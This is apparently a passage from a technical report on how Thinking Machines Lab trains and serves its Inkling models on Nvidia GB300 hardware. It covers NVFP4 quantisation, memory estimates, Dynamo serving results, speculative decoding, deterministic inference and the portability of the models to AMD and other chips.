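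### Training on GB300 racks

Thinking Machines trained Inkling and Inkling-Small on GB300 NVL72 racks. The fast links between the 72 GPUs in each rack suit a mixture-of-experts model. Any token may need any of Inkling's experts, which together take up far too much memory for one GPU, so engineers spread them over many GPUs. With 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs, for example, each GPU could hold four of the 256 experts in a layer. In each such layer, the GPU handling a token sends it to the GPUs that hold the six chosen experts, waits for their results and combines them.

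This creates a lot of traffic. Inside Inkling, each token is a list of 6,144 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Inkling mini nvfp4*, a page for a cut-down test copy of the model. If all six experts are on other GPUs, the sum is:

- One token at 16 bits per number: 6,144 × 2 bytes = 12.3 kilobytes
- Six experts, there and back: 12 × 12.3 = 147 kilobytes
- All 64 layers that have routed experts: 9.4 megabytes

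In training, corrections travel back along the same routes, which roughly doubles the traffic to 19 megabytes per token. Training on a batch of a million tokens could therefore move up to 19 terabytes. With older servers that link only eight GPUs, most of this traffic would cross the slower network between servers. A Vera Rubin GPU's links inside the rack are also several times as fast as its links to the outside.

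In September 2025, SGLang, an open-source project that makes software for serving models, reported results for a DeepSeek model with its experts spread over many GPUs in GB200 NVL72 racks. The model processed prompts 3.8 times as fast as on older Nvidia GPUs and generated answers 4.8 times as fast. The newer racks also have faster chips, so the links between GPUs account for only part of that gain.

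In reinforcement learning, some GPUs generate answers while others use the scores for those answers to update the model's weights. The network also has to carry the updated weights to the GPUs generating answers. A full 16-bit copy of Inkling is nearly two terabytes, so a slow network would leave those GPUs using old weights for longer. Google Cloud says its Jupiter network makes these transfers almost instantaneous for Thinking Machines, but it published no timings.

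Thinking Machines also uses Google's software to distribute work among machines, keep records and replace failed hardware. It combines this with its own system for caching data on each machine, so that training can continue while the same infrastructure serves customers. If another company hosts the gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, the lab may have to replace some of Google's software, even though the GPUs would still come from Nvidia.

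### The NVFP4 number format

NVFP4 stores each number in four bits, which allows only 16 codes. They stand for zero and for plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, as Heji Study Blog's *FP4 at Scale* (2026) explains. Most weights are small fractions, so the format also stores scales that stretch or shrink these values to fit:

1. The software divides the weights into blocks of 16.
2. It finds the largest weight in a block, ignoring signs, and divides it by 6. The result is the block's scale, which it stores in eight bits.
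3. It divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds to the nearest allowed value.
4. When the GPU needs the weights, it multiplies the stored values by the scale.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.30, so the scale is 0.05. The table shows what happens to five of the block's 16 weights.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored value | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
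| 0.30 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 5.2 | 6 | 0.30 | +0.04 |
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.07 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

The errors can be large for individual weights, but many cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products. An unusually large weight causes a bigger problem. If one weight in the block were 3.0, the scale would be 0.5, and every weight smaller than 0.125 in magnitude would become zero.

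Small blocks limit this damage to the large weight's 15 neighbours. *Four Over Six* (2025) notes that MXFP4, an open format that AMD's chips support, has blocks of 32. MXFP4's scales are also coarser, because they can only be powers of two. But it takes slightly less memory, averaging 4.25 bits per weight against 4.5 for NVFP4.

Four-bit training is harder than four-bit serving. To get the full speed of Blackwell's four-bit circuits, a lab has to round both matrices it multiplies. In training, these include the weights, the model's intermediate results and the corrections to the weights, and the rounding errors can build up over a long run. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens this way and matched the accuracy of eight-bit training. It kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision and spread unusually large values across their neighbours before rounding.

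Nvidia also rounded the corrections up or down at random, with better odds for the nearer allowed value. A value of 2.4 becomes 3 40% of the time and 2 the other 60%, so the average is still 2.4. Ordinary rounding would turn it into 2 every time and push the model steadily in one direction.

Thinking Machines Lab trained most of the weights in its released model Inkling 2 Mini directly in the four-bit NVFP4 format, which allowed the model to adjust to the rounding as it learned. The company kept the last four layers in an eight-bit format. For Inkling, it released a 16-bit original and an NVFP4 version, which suggests that it rounded the weights after training.

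### The memory needed for Inkling

Inkling's 975 billion parameters take up 1,950 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At exactly four bits each, they would take up 487.5 gigabytes, but the NVFP4 version takes up about 592 because it also includes the scales and Thinking Machines left parts of the model at 16 bits.

An eight-bit scale for every 16 weights adds half a bit per weight. vLLM, another open-source serving project, confirms in its code documentation that only the routed experts use NVFP4. From the file size, it is possible to estimate how many parameters that is:

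- 945 billion parameters at 4.5 bits: 532 gigabytes
- 30 billion parameters at 16 bits: 60 gigabytes
- Total: 592 gigabytes

By this estimate, the scales account for about 59 gigabytes of the excess and the 16-bit parameters for about 45. Roughly 15 billion of the 16-bit parameters belong to the routed experts in the first layer that has any, which the company also left at full precision. The rest include the attention layers, the shared experts and the table that turns tokens into numbers.

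Compressing those parts as well would save little memory and could hurt quality. Hugging Face's *Inkling Small MXFP4*, the page for a compressed copy of Inkling-Small, makes this argument for the smaller model, whose compressed experts hold 251 billion of its 276 billion parameters.

Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) recommends four B300 or GB200 GPUs for the smaller NVFP4 version of Inkling and eight for the 16-bit version.

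When the model serves one user, NVFP4 reduces time by a smaller proportion than memory. Of the 41 billion parameters active for each token, about 22 billion belong to the routed experts, which NVFP4 compresses, and the other 19 billion mostly remain at 16 bits. The GPUs therefore read about 50 gigabytes of weights per token instead of 82, or 39% less, although the whole file is 70% smaller. The reduction is larger when many users share the machine, because their tokens together use more of the compressed experts.

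### The path of a request through Dynamo

Nvidia's Dynamo software distributes requests among GPUs and works on top of an engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which runs the model. Nvidia's *Inkling NVFP4* is a recipe for running the model with Dynamo, mainly for AI agents that work through long sessions.

In the recipe's test workload, a typical request has about 64,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, and the system has already processed about 90% of the input. If a coding agent's session fits that pattern, its next request goes through these steps:

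1. Dynamo sends the request to a copy of the model that still has the earlier part of the session in memory.
2. Four GPUs read the roughly 6,400 new tokens together.
3. The model writes the 400-token answer, drafting several tokens at a time.

The first step saves the most work. As a model processes tokens, it stores intermediate results for each one to avoid recalculating them. These results are specific to one session and take up a lot of memory, so they normally stay with the GPUs that produced them. If Dynamo sent the request to a different copy of the model, that copy might have to process all 64,000 tokens, ten times as many as the copy that already holds the results.

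In the second step, each GPU holds a slice of the model's large matrices and calculates part of every result. The GPUs combine their parts several times in each layer, which also requires fast links. The weights take up about 148 of the 288 gigabytes on each GB300, which leaves room for stored sessions.

Processing a prompt and generating an answer put different demands on a GPU. The model can process thousands of prompt tokens at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic circuits busy, but it generates only a few tokens at a time, and the GPU spends much of that step waiting for data from memory. An operator can run the two steps on separate GPUs so that a long prompt doesn't interrupt other users' answers. The GPUs that process the prompt then have to send the stored results to the ones that generate the answer.

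Nvidia tested both arrangements on eight GB300 GPUs with a recording of 3,541 agent requests. In the shared arrangement, each group of four GPUs processed input and generated output. In the divided arrangement, four GPUs processed input and the other four generated output.

| Arrangement | Requests at once | Tokens a second per GPU | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 20 | 192.4 | 0.36 seconds |
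| Divided | 16 | 144.0 | 1.3 seconds |

The shared arrangement produced a third more tokens per GPU. The system had already processed most of the input, so reading took only about 5% of the GPUs' time, and setting aside half the GPUs for it wasted capacity. Separate GPUs might still be worthwhile for a service that receives long new documents, and Nvidia recommends them to operators who need to expand reading and writing capacity independently.

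The recipe's GB300 version still accepts only text, although Inkling can also process images and sound. If an operator forces it to accept an image, no error message appears, but the model never receives the image and makes up an answer from the text alone.

### Drafting several tokens at once

A model normally needs a full pass through its layers for each token it writes. Inkling comes with eight small extra networks that guess the next eight tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass, keeps the correct ones up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own, so a pass can produce up to nine tokens. A wrong guess wastes some computation but does not make the answer worse, because the main model discards it.

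According to vLLM's *thinkingmachines/Inkling*, four GB200 GPUs produce 380 tokens a second per user with drafting and 140 without. Each pass with drafting yields 4.5 tokens on average, but the speed rises only 2.7 times because drafting and checking lengthen each pass from about 7 milliseconds to about 12.

vLLM's figure of 380 is a maximum, and the speed for each user falls as more people share the GPUs. Speed also depends on how predictable the text is, since a small network can often guess long stretches of computer code but may guess less of an unusual piece of writing.

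LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) reports up to 171 tokens a second per user on Blackwell, less than half vLLM's figure. This does not prove SGLang is slower. Raschka points out that a fair speed comparison would need the same hardware, number format, low-level code and number of simultaneous requests.

### Identical answers to identical requests

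A model can give different answers to the same question even when it is set to always choose the most likely token. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

The problem starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

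A user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, because the server processes many users' requests together and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. Many engineers blamed varying answers on the GPU's thousands of cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but He's team showed that this was not the main cause. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time.

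The team rewrote three operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the number of requests. Attention was the hardest to rewrite. To process 1,000 stored tokens quickly, ordinary software might divide them into four groups of 250 on a quiet server and into fewer, larger groups on a busy one. The new version keeps the group size fixed. If the size is 256, for example, 1,000 tokens always form three groups of 256 and a final group of 232.

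To test this, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the new software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The cost in speed was considerable. The researchers measured how long one GPU took to answer 1,000 requests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

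| Software | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 26 seconds |
| First reproducible version | 55 seconds |
| Version with faster attention | 42 seconds |

The faster version still took about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM, so a server would handle 38% fewer requests. That is too expensive for most chat services but may be acceptable for finding bugs or checking research results. The team had not tried hard to make the code fast, so the slowdown could shrink. Its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than that of Nvidia's library.

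Reproducible answers can also help with reinforcement learning. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model usually calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In one experiment, training collapsed partway through when the researchers ignored this difference, but went smoothly when they either made the two calculations match exactly or used a standard mathematical correction. An exact match is therefore not essential, though it removes one possible cause when a training run fails.

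Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a reproducible mode for SGLang that builds on the Thinking Machines code.

Servers with Google's TPUs or ordinary processors have the same problem, so the method is not specific to Nvidia. But it guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software. A lab that generated answers on AMD chips and trained on Nvidia's would probably lose the exact match, so it has a reason to use one supplier for both.

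### Inkling on other hardware

Thinking Machines Lab did not limit its models to Nvidia's chips. For Inkling's release, it worked with outside companies to support open-source engines including vLLM, SGLang, TokenSpeed and llama.cpp. The table shows where people can run the model.

| Hardware | Version of Inkling | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | NVFP4 or 16-bit | None specific to the hardware |
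| Nvidia H200, an older GPU | NVFP4 or 16-bit | Converts four-bit weights back to 16 bits before calculating |
| AMD MI355X | MXFP4 | Needs a separately converted file |
| AMD MI300X | MXFP4 | Imitates four-bit arithmetic in software |
| Computers running llama.cpp | Versions down to about one bit | Less accurate at the smallest sizes |
| Apple computers with MLX | Four-bit | Text only |
| Google TPUs | None found | SGLang supports TPUs, but vLLM's hardware list for Inkling does not include them |

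AMD is the most practical alternative for a large service. vLLM has confirmed that four MI355X or MI300X GPUs can run Inkling with its full context of about a million tokens. Hugging Face's *Inkling-MXFP4* lists the AMD version at 85.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 88.1% for the 16-bit original, and at 96.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 96.4%. The page describes these scores as placeholders, so the size of any loss of accuracy is uncertain.

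The llama.cpp version matters less to Thinking Machines' business. According to Hugging Face, the one-bit files total about 270 gigabytes, 86% less than the original, and keep about 74% of the original's accuracy on a token-by-token measure.

Each new type of chip requires specialist work. Engineers have to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU. Inkling needs more new kernels than most models because of its unusual design:

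- It has its own way of representing the distance between tokens, for which vLLM uses a modified attention kernel.
- Its small filters between neighbouring tokens need their own stored data, which the engine must divide among the GPUs.
- Its routed experts need fast four-bit multiplication, and NVFP4 and MXFP4 store their scales differently.
- The GPUs have to exchange partial results with very little delay, and the fastest code for this is specific to the hardware.

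Others have already done much of this work for serving on AMD. It is harder to judge how much Thinking Machines would have to rewrite for training, because its training system is private. Its mathematical methods, including Muon, the algorithm that updates Inkling's large matrices, could move to any chip. Its code for four-bit training and for exchanging data between experts would probably need substantial changes. Models that it trains directly in NVFP4 would also have to be rounded again to run in MXFP4, and could lose some accuracy.

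Tinker's customers depend less on Nvidia hardware than Thinking Machines does, because their programs call general operations such as `forward_backward` and never control a GPU directly. Thinking Machines could move Tinker to other chips without customers having to rewrite their code, though their results might change slightly.

### What each company gains from joint design

If owning and powering a gigawatt costs about $9.7 billion a year, as in the earlier example, software that gets 10% more work out of the machines is worth nearly $1 billion a year to Thinking Machines. Nvidia's engineers know the details of the hardware long before outsiders do, and a lab of this size could not easily hire enough specialists to improve the software on its own.

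Thinking Machines is a useful test customer for Nvidia. Many users share its GPUs and fine-tune models in different ways, which creates a less predictable load than one large training run. Nvidia's Ian Buck said in Google Cloud's April announcement that optimising the whole system becomes "critical" as reinforcement learning grows more complex. Nvidia can use what it learns from Thinking Machines to improve software for other customers, and an open model that runs well on Nvidia's GPUs gives businesses another reason to buy them.

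The lab also takes on more risk than Nvidia. Each piece of code it writes only for Nvidia hardware makes switching more expensive and weakens its position in price negotiations. Nvidia would lose about 2% of its revenue if the lab left, while the lab could lose months of work. AMD support for serving gives Thinking Machines some bargaining power, since it could move serving to AMD first. This bargaining power may matter more as serving grows.

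### Software for Vera Rubin

No Inkling recipe or test result for Vera Rubin appears to have been public by early December 2026. Nvidia's Dynamo recipe for Inkling covers only GB300 and B200 GPUs, both from the Blackwell generation. Nvidia (2026) tested Inkling on GB200 for its model catalogue. The catalogue's Thinking Machines Lab entry, updated on 21 August, lists only the B300 and H200 as supported hardware. Nvidia used DeepSeek V4 Pro rather than Inkling for the Vera Rubin tests it published that month.

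The two companies may be doing the work privately, and they never promised to publish it. Much of the Blackwell software should also run on Vera Rubin, which supports NVFP4, links 72 GPUs in a rack as GB300 does, and works with the same open-source engines. Engineers would still have to adjust the kernels to use the new chips fully, but Thinking Machines could start with the software it has and improve it while the machines are running.
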